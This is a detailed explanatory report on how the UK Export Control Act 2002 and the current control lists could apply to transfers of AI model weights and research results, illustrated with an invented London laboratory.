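# UK Export Control Act powers over transfers of AI technology and model weights

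## What powers does the Export Control Act give ministers over technology?

The Export Control Act 2002 is the United Kingdom's main statute on strategic exports, which are goods and know-how that a government may want to keep from particular countries or users. It lets the Secretary of State prohibit or license the export of goods, the transfer of technology, technical help abroad, and trade in goods, including deals between foreign countries. Officials have mostly applied it to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses and can be as ordinary as bearings or lasers. But its wording is much broader. "Technology" covers almost any useful information and "transfer" covers an email or a conversation, so the Act could potentially be applied to artificial intelligence (AI).

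### Model weights and research results

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer feeds in enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs improve. A leading developer may spend months on this, and large sums on chips and electricity, to produce a single file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about the capacity of a consumer hard drive. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model, copy it, or train it further, for instance to remove its refusals to help with weapons. A customer who only uses the model over the internet can do much less, because the weights stay on the provider's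 computers.

Research results are harder to define. They include a method that makes training cheaper, the settings that worked in a large experiment, or the knowledge that a promising idea failed. Many would fit in an email, and some are known only to the people who did the work.

Suppose a laboratory warns the government that its AI systems have started to automate AI research itself. The fear is that better models will speed up research, which will produce still better models. A stolen or exported copy of the weights would then give its holder a research workforce as well as a product, and a two-page note on a training method might put its reader months ahead. Ministers could want to keep both the weights and the training methods in the country to deny them to a hostile state, to keep them within reach of British law, or to allow time for testing. They would also want to act early, since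 nobody can recall a file once others have copied it.

### From wartime emergency to the 2002 Act

For more than sixty years, British export control rested on the Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act 1939, which gave ministers a general power over imports and exports of goods. The Department of Trade and Industry's explanatory notes to the present Act, *Export Control Act 2002* (2002), describe the 1939 law as a temporary measure for the emergencies of the time. It was due to expire once an Order in Council, a formal decision by the monarch on ministers' advice, declared the emergency over. No government sought that declaration, and the Import and Export Control Act 1990 made the power permanent by deleting the expiry clause.

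A scandal over arms sales to Iraq finally discredited the arrangement. Customs prosecuted directors of Matrix Churchill, a Coventry machine-tool maker, for exports to Iraq, but the trial collapsed in 1992 after evidence from Alan Clark, a former minister, undermined the prosecution's case. The government asked Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge, to investigate. His report of February 1996 criticised the 1939 Act for giving Parliament no scrutiny of the orders ministers made under it and for not indicating what export controls were for. In a lecture soon afterwards, according to The Independent's *Labour feels the sting of Scott's criticism*, he described peacetime reliance on the 1939 powers as "a continuing abuse of power" and also blamed the Opposition for letting the 1990 Act through unopposed.

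His complaint was constitutional. The Court of Appeal had already declared the orders lawful when defendants in another prosecution, the Ordtec case, challenged the 1939 Act. Ministers pointed this out in the statement on the Scott report, which is reproduced in *Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)*, a page on the GlobalSecurity website. Ministers could therefore lawfully keep using an emergency power for decades after the emergency.

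A new government responded with a White Paper on 1 July 1998. Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, told the Commons that new legislation would deal with Scott's criticism that governments had an "unfettered power to impose whatever export controls" they wished (Hansard, *HC Deb 01 July 1998 vol 315 cc211-3W*, 1998). It would set out the permissible purposes of controls, and Parliament would scrutinise the orders. The Act that followed does both, but it makes a large exception for orders that expire within twelve months, which need not serve one of those purposes. Ministers therefore keep part of the 1939 power, but only for a short period and subject to a vote in Parliament.

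The White Paper also proposed extending control from goods to information, which is the most important change for AI. Lord Sainsbury of Turville, the minister who introduced the Bill in the Lords, explained that a firm needed a licence to post a military blueprint abroad on paper but not to email the same blueprint (Hansard, *HL Deb 08 January 2002 vol 630 cc468-518*, 2002). European rules had covered the electronic transfer of dual-use technology since September 2000, so an exporter could need permission to email a design with a possible military application but not to email the design of a weapon. Lord Scott, by then a peer, said in the same debate that witnesses to his inquiry had alerted him to this gap in the controls, and he welcomed the Bill for closing it.

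Others thought that extending controls from goods to information was a much bigger step than ministers admitted. Their example was cryptography, the mathematics of codes, which like AI is mostly software with mostly civil uses. In *Strategic Export Controls*, a response to the White Paper for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, Bohm, Brown and Gladman noted that the old controls covered software only in physical form, such as a CD or a printed listing. They warned that under the new proposals a researcher might need a licence for every fax and email on cryptography that crossed a border, and that the rules might reach the teaching of overseas students at British universities. They wanted any new control limited to commercial transactions. Parliament instead added a protection for scientific communication and published information, which ministers may override only so far as necessary.

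Industry was concerned about companies that work across borders. In October 2001 Robert Key, a Conservative MP, moved an amendment to exempt transfers "within a company or group", as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 2* (2001) records. The Act as passed contains no such exemption, so ministers can control the transfer of a file from a London laboratory to its parent company in California.

### The four kinds of control

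The Act received Royal Assent on 24 July 2002, and its main powers came into force on 30 October 2003. Sections 1 to 4 each give ministers the power to impose one kind of control.

| Control | What ministers may prohibit or regulate | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Export (section 1) | Sending or taking goods out of the UK | A manufacturer ships a machine tool to a customer overseas |
| Transfer (section 2) | Passing on technology by any means other than exporting goods | An engineer emails a design to a colleague abroad, or explains it by phone |
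| Technical assistance (section 3) | Services outside the UK that help someone develop, produce or use goods or technology | A technician flies out to repair a customer's equipment |
| Trade (section 4) | Buying, selling or moving goods, and arranging such deals | An agent in London brings together a foreign seller and a buyer in a third country |

Whether export controls or transfer controls apply depends on whether the technology leaves on a physical medium. A traveller who carries model weights out of Heathrow on a hard drive exports goods, while a colleague who uploads the same file to a server in Virginia makes a transfer. An order that covered only one of these would leave the other uncontrolled.

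Ministers can also control some transfers that never cross the UK border. They can regulate a transfer between two places abroad if a United Kingdom person makes or controls it. The term includes British nationals and companies incorporated in any part of the UK. Ministers can also regulate a transfer from one person in the UK to another if there is reason to believe that someone may use the technology abroad.

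Ministers may use the powers in sections 3 and 4 only for controls that correspond to, or connect with, an export or transfer control (or certain European rules that still apply in Northern Ireland). For example, if ministers controlled transfers of a model's weights, they could also control technical assistance by British engineers who go abroad to help a foreign laboratory run that model. In its notes, the Department of Trade and Industry gave a similar example of a UK company that provides help overseas through a foreign employee. Trade controls fit AI less well because section 4 concerns goods. Its wording would cover a broker of AI chips more easily than a broker who found buyers for a file of model weights.

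### Control orders and licences

Those four sections prohibit nothing until the Secretary of State makes a control order, which is a statutory instrument (law that a minister makes under a power delegated by Parliament). Baroness Miller of Hendon, for the Conservatives, complained in the Lords debate that this left the substance of the law to be filled in later. Lord Sainsbury defended this by saying that technologies and the international situation change, so ministers must be able to amend the detail often.

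Ministers often amend the Export Control Order 2008, the main instrument today, and they don't need a new Act of Parliament to do so. In October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the next changes in its *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). These changes, planned for early December, would update the lists of military and dual-use items, including the entries for semiconductor manufacturing equipment and advanced computing.

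Section 7 sets out what an order may contain. An order usually forbids an activity without a licence and makes breach a criminal offence with a maximum sentence of up to ten years, compared with seven under the 1939 regime. It can also create exceptions, require firms to keep records and hand over information, give powers to the people who enforce it, treat different cases differently, and amend other Acts of Parliament. Ministers can therefore restrict a technology without banning it outright. They can forbid transfers to every country or to a few, and can impose a total ban by requiring a licence and granting none.

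For an exporter, the process starts with the control lists. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the next steps. The exporter applies to the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), the government's licensing body, with technical specifications and details of who will use the item and for what. Specialists check whether the item is on a list. If it is, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence assess the application against published criteria, such as the risk that the buyer will divert the item to someone else, and the National Cyber Security Centre advises on sensitive computer technology. If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet to discuss it. Applicants who are refused a licence can appeal.

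ECJU received 14,849 applications in 2025 for the standard individual licence, which typically covers specified items for a specified recipient. Much trade avoids that process through open general licences, which any exporter who meets the conditions can register to use. Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new Open General Export Licence for dual use items* (2026) reported that one such licence took effect on 25 June 2026 and that its low-risk destinations include the United States, Japan and the EU member states. A minister who put model weights on a control list would therefore have to decide whether to exclude them from licences like this one, because otherwise the listing might do little to stop transfers to the United States.

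### Who does what

The Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department. In practice they belong to the business secretary, who decides what to control and has the final word on each licence. In July 2026, a reorganisation set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* turned the Department for Business and Trade into the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Jonathan Reynolds took office as its Secretary of State on 21 July (Privy Council, 2026). The same reorganisation gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The Cabinet Office might well be the department that receives a warning about automated AI research, while the business secretary holds the power to make a control order.

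ECJU runs the licensing system with staff from the business department, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) enforces the controls and investigates breaches, working with Border Force at the ports. Independent prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. This system developed around physical cargo. Ministers acknowledged in *The Government's proposals for secondary legislation under the Export Control Act* (2003) that an electronic transfer never passes through customs clearance at a port.

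Parliament checks control orders but does not vote on individual licences. Either House can annul an ordinary control order, and a twelve-month order lapses unless both Houses approve it within 40 days, not counting longer breaks in sittings. Ministers must also report to Parliament every year, and the Commons Business and Trade Committee questions them about their decisions. A group of select committees asked to examine licence applications before ministers decided them, but the government refused, saying this would delay exports.

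The remaining questions for AI are whether ministers can use these powers to stop model weights and research results leaving the country, and what they cannot stop, either because the Act does not cover it or because nobody could enforce the rule.

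## Do model weights and research results count as technology under the Act?

Model weights and research results almost certainly count as technology, because Parliament defined the term extremely widely. Section 2(6) of the *Export Control Act 2002* treats information as technology, even when it is part of a piece of software, if it is "capable of use in connection with" developing, making or using goods or software, or with business or "an activity of any other kind whatsoever". The definition therefore includes everyday information such as recipes and timetables.

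The phrase "capable of use" is broad because it covers any information that someone could use, whatever its author intended. Where Parliament wanted a stricter test, it wrote one, as in the Schedule to the Act, which refers to technology "intended, designed or adapted" for military use. "In connection with" is also broad, because the information need not be essential, or even important, to the activity. The orders ministers have made use narrower definitions, so a file can be technology under the Act and still not need a licence today.

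Section 2 lets ministers control technology "of any description" and describe it by its possible uses. An order could therefore specify the weights of models above a certain size, or weights that someone could use to automate AI research. But it could not go beyond the statutory definition, so weights must count as "information" to be controlled.

### Are weights information?

A sceptic could argue that model weights are not "information", even if they meet the rest of the definition, because no engineer can read a fact from a file of numbers such as 0.0173.

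Emotional Perception AI, a company seeking a patent, made a similar argument in court. Its invention recommended music and other files using a neural network, the type of system that has weights. Patent law excludes computer programs "as such", so the company wanted to show that its network was not a program. NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026) recounts its argument that a network contains no sequence of logical instructions. The company also told the Court of Appeal that it is normally impossible to understand how a network reaches its answers, even after training. An exporter could extend this argument by claiming that information must inform somebody, which weights do not, so weights are more like a machine part than a blueprint.

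A copyright case offers some further support. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The judge said, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the weights do not store those works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

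The Act's wording supports counting information as technology even if people can't read it. Companies usually distribute software as machine code, which hardly anyone can read, yet section 2(6) expressly includes information in software. The government's notes to the *Export Control Act 2002* also give "information obtainable from a computer disk" as a reason for controlling the disk. Government guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, last updated in 2021, requires a licence for controlled technology whether or not the sender has made it unreadable by encrypting it.

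The Court of Appeal also rejected the argument in a 2024 patent judgment, published by The National Archives. It held that a network's weights are a computer program because a different set of weights makes the machine process information differently. It noted that humans also struggle to read machine code, and considered it irrelevant that a training process had produced the weights.

The Supreme Court allowed the company's appeal in February 2026, but on another ground. It thought the lower court's definition of a computer, "a machine which processes information", was too broad because, according to NIPC Law, it would include smoke detectors and jukeboxes. It still agreed that a neural network is a program. The court's summary of the judgment, *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), describes the network as a set of instructions for manipulating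 data, whatever machine runs it.

That description covers the whole network, including the mathematical functions that combine the weights, so a file of weights alone might be only part of a program. This would not help an exporter much. Weights that are software carry information comprised in software, and weights that are only data for a program to read are still information that someone can use to run software.

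Neither case decides what "information" means in export law. But the patent judgments deal directly with the claim that unreadable numbers are different in kind from ordinary code, while the Getty ruling concerns whether the model contained copies of particular pictures. Someone who studied thousands of photographs and wrote down rules of composition would have copied none of them, but would still have written down information. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty had obtained permission to appeal, but the appeal concerns the phrase "infringing copy", which does not appear in the Export Control Act.

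The Act's age is not much of an obstacle either. The Court of Appeal drew on an earlier Supreme Court case about whether a 1994 tax rule for newspapers covered digital editions. The class of things a statutory expression covers can grow even though its meaning stays fixed. This does not always widen a statute, and the newspaper publisher lost its case. But "information" is a much more general word than "newspaper", and section 2(6) does not limit it to a particular format.

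Lawyers disagree about whether the current rules cover model weights. Azman (2025), a barrister, writes in *Owning the Code, Losing Control* that it "remains debated" whether trained weights are "specific information", the phrase in the Export Control Order 2008. Azman concludes that they are technology when they contain what someone needs to use or reproduce a model's function. That debate is about the order's wording, which is narrower than the Act's. Under the Act, a laboratory would probably do better to challenge the purpose or necessity of a control than to argue that weights contain no information.

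### Code, data, logs and advice

Research results are easier to classify. Training code is software that engineers can read. A dataset is information that a developer can use to build a model, even if all of it came from the public web. However, section 8 gives special protection to information that is already generally available.

Experiment logs record the settings of each training run, how quickly the model's errors fell, and which runs failed. Even a log of failures is capable of use, since a competitor who reads it can avoid paying for the same failed runs. An unpublished method qualifies whether it fills a forty-page report or one line of a chat message. Spoken advice also counts, such as an engineer telling a colleague to halve a certain setting late in training, because it is information about developing software.

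Skill is harder to classify as technology. An experienced researcher may be able to tell that a training run is going wrong without being able to explain how they know. If the researcher never puts this knowledge into words, it is difficult to say that any information has passed to someone else. Ministers would have to rely on section 3, which covers services such as helping a foreign laboratory in person, but only when the help is given outside the UK.

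### Four routes for a transfer

The Act defines "transfer" as broadly as "technology". The definition includes speech and excludes only the export of goods that hold the technology. The University of Cambridge (2025) reminds its staff that Teams calls, Zoom calls and remote access to stored files can count as transfers.

The Act allows wider controls on speech than the present order imposes. According to *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, a telephone call is currently covered only if the speaker reads out a document containing the technology, or describes it closely enough to have much the same result. The order would not cover an engineer explaining a training method from memory on a call to California, but ministers could make one that did.

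Section 2(2) sets out four routes that a control may cover.

| Route | From a person or place | To a person or place | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | In the UK | Abroad | None |
| (b) | Abroad | Abroad | A United Kingdom person makes or controls the transfer |
| (c) | In the UK | In the UK | There is reason to believe that the technology may be used abroad |
| (d) | Abroad | In the UK | Both of the conditions for (b) and (c) |

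Route (a) is the ordinary case, and it applies regardless of nationality, to an American visiting London as much as to a British citizen. It also applies if an engineer in California copies a file from a server in Slough, because the transfer is from a place in the UK. Route (c) doesn't require anything to cross a border, so the Act can come close to regulating research inside the country.

The words "person or place" allow ministers to control the transfer of a file to a foreign cloud server even if nobody abroad ever opens it. Under current guidance, however, the destination is wherever the intended recipient is, regardless of the server's location.

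Different powers apply to carrying a hard drive abroad, which is an export of goods, and handing it over inside the UK, which is a transfer. Section 1 lets ministers define goods by the information recorded on them, so an export order could cover any device that holds certain weights, without listing types of device. Oddly, ministers could control emailing weights to the Isle of Man but not taking them there on a hard drive. The island is outside the UK, so the email is a route (a) transfer, but section 11 provides that taking goods there is not an export.

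### United Kingdom persons and the London laboratories

Routes (b) and (d) apply only if a United Kingdom person is involved. Under section 11, the term covers companies incorporated in the UK, Scottish partnerships, British citizens and several smaller categories of individuals, such as British Nationals (Overseas), a status that many people from Hong Kong hold. Residence is irrelevant, so a British citizen who has lived in San Francisco for twenty years is still a United Kingdom person. An American does not become one by living in London, nor does a Delaware company by opening an office there.

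Under section 2, the transfer itself must be "by, or within the control of" such a person. Sections 3 and 4, on technical assistance and trade, differ slightly in that they extend to anyone who acts under a United Kingdom person's control. The Act does not define control, so a court would probably look at who can authorise a copy, who holds the credentials, and whose instructions the staff follow.

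This is a serious limit for a British subsidiary of an American company, because the subsidiary does not control its parent. If the parent's American staff copy weights from Virginia to Oregon on the parent's authority, no route applies, even if London engineers did most of the work on the model. If a British citizen on the parent's staff makes the copy, the transfer is arguably "by" a United Kingdom person, in which case ministers could prohibit it. The parent could avoid that prohibition by having an American employee make the copy instead.

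The main London laboratories fit this pattern. Companies House, the official register, lists DeepMind Technologies Limited, Google's AI laboratory, as controlled by Deepmind Holdings Limited, another company incorporated in England and Wales. Alphabet, Google's American parent, was the registered controller until November 2019 and still heads the group. The register also shows that OpenAI UK Ltd dates from September 2022 and Anthropic Limited from January 2023. These British companies are all United Kingdom persons, but their American parents are not. The register does not record which company in a group holds the model weights or who may authorise a copy. Ministers would need to know at least who may authorise a copy before relying on route (b).

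They would have an easier time with research results because so many of the researchers are in London. Google DeepMind employs around 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI had only about 30 researchers in London when it announced its expansion in early 2026, but its chief research officer said that staff there would "own key components" of its frontier research. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports that the company has since taken an office for 544 people, due to open in 2027. Anthropic has 200 staff in London and plans an office for 800, according to Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*. Route (a) applies when any of these people sends a finding to head office, wherever the weights are.

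### An example laboratory

Larkfield AI Limited is an invented company incorporated in England, and its engineers work in London. Its only shareholder, Larkfield Inc. of Delaware, runs the group's main data centre in Virginia. Suppose that ministers have made an order controlling model weights and training methods to the full extent that sections 1 and 2 allow.

| What happens | Classification | What Larkfield could dispute |
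|---|---|---|
| A London engineer uploads weights to Virginia | Transfer, route (a) | Very little |
| A London engineer downloads weights from Virginia | Transfer, route (d), if at all | Who makes or controls the transfer, and whether anyone may use the weights abroad |
| Larkfield AI Limited moves weights from Virginia to Iceland | Transfer, route (b) and perhaps (a) | Whether the British company controls the move |
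| An engineer emails a result to a colleague in Zurich | Transfer, route (a) | Whether section 8 protects scientific communication of this kind |
| An engineer in London hands a drive of weights to a foreign visitor | Transfer, route (c), then an export of goods when the visitor leaves | Whether there was reason to expect use abroad |
| The company posts weights on a public website | Transfer, route (a) | Whether section 8 protects the publication |

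Current licensing practice would treat the upload more leniently in some circumstances. *Exporting military or dual-use technology* describes a company that needs no licence to keep naval gun designs on foreign servers because only staff in the UK can open them. That changes if a person abroad controls access. Maintenance staff at a cloud provider don't count, as long as they are not the intended recipients and the owner has protected the files. But Larkfield Inc.'s own researchers will use the weights, so officials would treat the upload as a transfer to the United States.

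The download is the weakest case for control. In a similar case study, an American employee working temporarily in Britain downloads technology to which the US company controls access. The employee doesn't need a UK licence for the download, because the technology is coming in, but does need one to fly home with it on a laptop. The same would be true at Larkfield. Once a copy is in London, route (a) applies to sending it out again, even if American engineers created it in America. A cautious parent company might therefore keep its weights out of Britain and have the London staff work on them remotely. The order would still apply to the London staff, since sending any new training method to Virginia would be a route (a) transfer.

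The move from Virginia to Iceland is more complicated. If Larkfield AI Limited has its own authority over the weights and orders the move, it is a United Kingdom person making a transfer between two foreign places, and route (b) applies. If the person who types the command is in London, route (a) may also apply, since it covers a transfer "by a person" in the UK wherever the file starts. The guidance supports this reading, because it treats a UK employee who sends technology from a server in Iceland to a recipient in South Africa as making a transfer from the UK. Larkfield could reply that route (b) exists specifically for movements between foreign places, and that its condition about United Kingdom persons would serve much less purpose if route (a) covered those movements too. The question matters most when an American engineer in London carries out an instruction from the parent, because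 route (b) might not apply, leaving only route (a).

The email to Zurich is straightforward because the colleague's location is what counts. The colleague's nationality makes no difference, and neither does working for the same group, since Parliament declined to exempt transfers within a group. The guidance tells senders to check where the recipient is before emailing controlled technology, and it warns companies about systems that automatically forward messages to someone overseas.

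Handing over the drive and flying abroad with it are separate events. Under current rules, a handover inside the UK needs a licence only if the technology is for weapons of mass destruction outside the UK. Taking controlled technology abroad on a device needs a licence even if the traveller doesn't intend to share it, as the University of Cambridge warns its staff. An order using route (c) could prohibit the handover itself, while the laboratory still has the drive. Ministers would need reason to believe somebody may use the weights abroad, and a visitor's return ticket to Seoul would probably be enough.

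Public posting gives anyone the file itself, unlike hosted access. The transfer takes place at upload if the website's server is abroad, or when someone abroad downloads the file if the server is in Britain. Any licence would have to be in place before the posting, as the guidance already requires when overseas members of a group will be able to open a file as soon as someone saves it. The Act is of little use once the file is public. For example, none of the four routes applies if a Canadian in Toronto downloads the weights and sends them to a friend in Seoul.

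## Do the export controls now in force already cover AI models?

The current controls mostly do not cover AI models. The control lists deal with AI mainly through hardware, so a laboratory can usually send the weights of a general-purpose model abroad without a licence. It may need one if the model was built or modified for a purpose on the lists, or if the government has warned the laboratory about a particular end user. Neither exception does much to control the transfers that would probably worry ministers most, those in which a London laboratory sends weights or training methods to its American parent.

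### The Order and the Regulation

Two instruments contain most of the rules. Ministers made the first, *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008), under the Act. Schedule 2 lists military items, Schedule 3 lists some dual-use items that the UK has chosen to control by itself, and several articles deal with dangerous end uses. The second is an EU regulation, *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), whose Annex I is the main dual-use list. Great Britain kept it after Brexit as "assimilated" law, with the Secretary of State in place of the EU's national authorities. Northern Ireland follows the EU's newer version of the regulation.

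Both instruments apply to files as well as goods. Article 3 of the Order forbids anyone to transfer military software or technology "by electronic means" without a licence, which includes transfers by fax, telephone and all other electronic media. Under the Regulation, emailing files abroad is an export, and so is "making available in an electronic form" to people outside the UK. A company that gives staff in Boston access to a folder of listed designs may therefore have exported them, even if nobody there has opened a file yet. The government's cloud guidance is consistent with this because its test depends on the recipients, not the server.

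The controls mostly do not cover knowledge that people carry abroad in their heads. Article 7 of the Regulation excludes transmissions of technology that involve people crossing a border. The Order controls non-electronic transfers, such as conversations, only where there is a link to weapons of mass destruction. Without such a link, an engineer could fly to Seoul and explain a listed dual-use technique at a whiteboard without a licence, but would need one to email the same explanation.

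The Regulation also applies to fewer people than the Act could. For electronic transfers, it defines the exporter as a person "resident or established in the United Kingdom" who decides to transmit the technology or make it available. Suppose Larkfield Inc., the invented Delaware parent of a British subsidiary, decides to copy a listed file from a server in Slough. Larkfield Inc. may not be established in the UK, and the subsidiary did not make the decision, so there may be no exporter under the Regulation. The prohibitions in the Order avoid this problem because they begin with "no person shall".

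### Narrower definitions than the Act's

The Order defines software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. A complete model, with the code that runs it, probably meets this definition because the Supreme Court has treated a neural network as a program, although it did so in a patent case. Whether a file of weights alone meets it is more doubtful, because the file contains numbers for other instructions to use.

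If weights are not software, they might still be technology, but the Order's general definition of technology is narrower than the Act's. It mentions only the development, production or use of goods, while the Act's definition also extends to software and any other activity.

Research results fit this definition awkwardly. A new way to train a model is information about developing software, and software is not goods. Officials could argue that the method is also information about using computers, which are goods, and that the same is true of weights. A laboratory's lawyers would object that this reading covers information about anything a person can do on a computer, but the phrase "capable of use in connection with" is nearly that broad already.

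The argument may never matter in practice, because the lists are stricter. They generally define technology as specific information necessary for developing, producing or using something. Under Annex I, the technology must also be "required" for a listed item for most entries, meaning that it is peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that put the item on the list. General know-how about machine learning would rarely pass this test, even if it were useful to someone designing a listed product.

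### AI on the control lists

Entry 4A004 in Annex I, for years the one that sounded most like modern AI, does not cover today's models. It covers "neural computers", machines whose hardware can adjust the weights of the connections between their parts. Today's models run on ordinary digital chips and keep their weights in memory.

In 2024 the government added controls much closer to the AI industry. *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), which ministers made on 7 March and which took effect on 1 April, added entries to Schedule 3 of the Order for quantum computers, cryogenic electronics, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips. The prohibitions on these items apply to every destination.

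The entry for advanced chips shows how precisely a control list can describe AI hardware. A chip needs a licence if it can exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips and has a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more. To calculate the performance figure, the exporter multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The 2024 Regulations give the example of a chip with two processors that each perform 200 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

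2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

That chip is above the performance threshold. The accompanying notes refer to units containing "zero or more modifiable weights" to define a type of circuit, so that exporters know which operations to count. Those words don't control any set of weights.

The related entries for software and technology leave models out too. The software entries cover programs for certain chipmaking and cryogenic equipment, but none covers programs for advanced AI chips. One entry covers technology for those chips, but only for their development and production. Even if model weights are information for using a chip, they are not normally information for designing or making one. A laboratory could therefore need a licence to ship its computers to California but not to send the model that runs on them.

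In December 2025 the government moved these entries without changing that position. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), a notice to exporters, explains that they moved from Schedule 3 to a new "500 series" in Annex I, to match the EU rules that apply in Northern Ireland. The advanced chips moved to entry 3A501a16, computers containing them to 4A507, and quantum computers to 4A506. The notice lists 23 entries, of which 17 moved and six were new. Twenty are for equipment, components or materials, two are for technology and one is for software, and none names an AI model or its weights.

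The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the latest change in October. Ministers laid the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026 (SI 2026/1150) before Parliament on 3 November, and the regulations were due to come into force on 1 December 2026. The department's phrase "advanced computing technologies" could include AI models in ordinary English, but the department did not mention models or weights in its notice.

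A parallel EU update suggests that the phrase refers to hardware. The European Commission adopted its changes on 14 September 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes the additions on advanced computing as integrated circuits and electronic assemblies. *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (Bollhalder, 2026), a guide for Swiss exporters, also lists advanced integrated circuits under that heading. The British and EU updates both follow the 2025 decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, so they probably have much in common. They may still differ, though, and the British notice only summarises the entries. The evidence is strong that the 2026 Regulations do not list general-purpose models, but an exporter would need to check the full entries.

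Ministers also have limited freedom to add model weights to Annex I unilaterally. Article 15 of the Regulation lets them update the list in line with commitments the UK has accepted in international export control arrangements. Without such a commitment on weights, they would need to use the Act. The 2024 Regulations relied on both powers, and used the Act to put the new national controls in the Order.

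### Models built for a listed purpose

Many entries on the control lists define software by what it does, so they can cover an AI model without mentioning "AI" or "weights". If such an entry controls a conventional program, it also controls a neural network that does the same job.

| Model | Entry | Function that the entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| A model built to guide a listed missile | ML21, military list | Software specially designed or modified to operate listed military equipment |
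| A model that enables a civilian drone to attack targets | ML21, military list | Software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment |
| A model that reconstructs a chip's design from microscope images | 3D507, dual-use list | Software designed to extract chip layouts from such images, align the layers and produce a usable design |
| A model adapted to write code that breaks into computers and avoids detection | 4D004, dual-use list | Software specially designed or modified to generate "intrusion software" |

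The two military examples come from the version of Schedule 2 that *The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2015* (2015) introduced. If an exporter sent only the weights and argued that they were not software, the entry for military technology, ML22, might apply instead. ML22 covers technology required for listed military items, and weights trained to guide a particular missile are clearly connected to that missile.

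General-purpose models are harder to classify because these entries usually require software to be "specially designed or modified" for the purpose, an expression that Annex I does not define. A frontier model may write intrusion software very well, but it may also draft contracts and correct homework, and its developer can say that it did not design the model specifically for any of these tasks. On that view, even a dangerous ability does not put the model on the list unless the developer specifically sought it.

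Officials have a better argument based on the word "modified". Suppose Larkfield trains its general model further on thousands of successful computer break-ins, for a customer who tests security systems. The new version could fall within 4D004 even though it keeps all its other abilities. The position is less clear if the same examples were a small part of the original training. Training records would then be important evidence, because they could show whether the developer built the ability deliberately or discovered it afterwards.

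Under this test, a small model with a single listed function may need a licence, while a much larger model that performs the function better may not. The test made more sense when useful software usually had a definite purpose.

A model's output can also need a licence when the model does not. The 2024 controls cover technology for making gate-all-around transistors, a recent transistor design, and expressly include "process recipes", the settings for a particular manufacturing step. If a British provider's model gave an unpublished recipe to a customer in another country, the answer might be a controlled transfer. The cloud guidance is concerned with people who can open the controlled technology, and this customer can only send questions to the model, although one could argue that hosted access makes the model itself "available" abroad.

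### Public information and basic research

Annex I does not control software or technology in the public domain, even if it falls within a dual-use entry. The Order defines "in the public domain" as "available without restriction upon further dissemination", and copyright restrictions alone do not take something out of the public domain. Annex I also excludes technology that is basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not directed at a specific practical aim.

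An open-weight model under a permissive licence is the clearest case of technology that is in the public domain for dual-use export controls, because anyone can download the file and share it. This holds even if the developer still owns the copyright. A person in Leeds may therefore send a copy to a friend in Singapore without a dual-use licence, whatever the model can do.

Some models with downloadable weights come with tighter terms. A developer may require users to accept a contract, ban certain uses, or insist that any later recipient accept the same conditions. A ban on certain uses does not necessarily restrict sharing the file, but a rule about who may receive copies does. The developer could argue that such a rule does not count because it rests solely on copyright, but that argument is weaker if the rule also rests on a contract. The label "open" on a download page therefore does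 not establish that a model is free of restrictions that count.

Closed weights are not in the public domain, and a laboratory that sells access to them will struggle to show that they are basic research. The basic research exclusion also covers technology but not software. If weights are software, even a university team that trained a model purely out of curiosity could not rely on the exclusion, and would need another argument that the model was outside the list.

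Research results are more likely to qualify for the basic research exclusion. A study of why neural networks learn certain patterns might be covered, but a log showing which settings made Larkfield's next product cheaper to train would not. Many findings fall in between, since an explanation of how models learn can also suggest a faster way to train them. The exclusion depends on the principal aim of the work, so a discovery that turns out to be useful by accident may still qualify. Section 8 of the Act separately protects scientific communication.

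Most laboratories do not currently need these exclusions to transfer general-purpose models, because the list would not cover those transfers anyway. The exclusions would matter much more if ministers added model weights to the list. If ministers kept the public-domain exclusion, the new entry would apply to a closed model until someone lawfully published it.

### A notice to one laboratory

Ministers can also require a licence for an item that is not on any list. *UK strategic export controls*, the government's general guidance, calls these powers "catch-all" or "end-use" controls. They depend on how an item may be used after it leaves the country. The main ones cover only dual-use items, but a capable general-purpose model easily qualifies as one.

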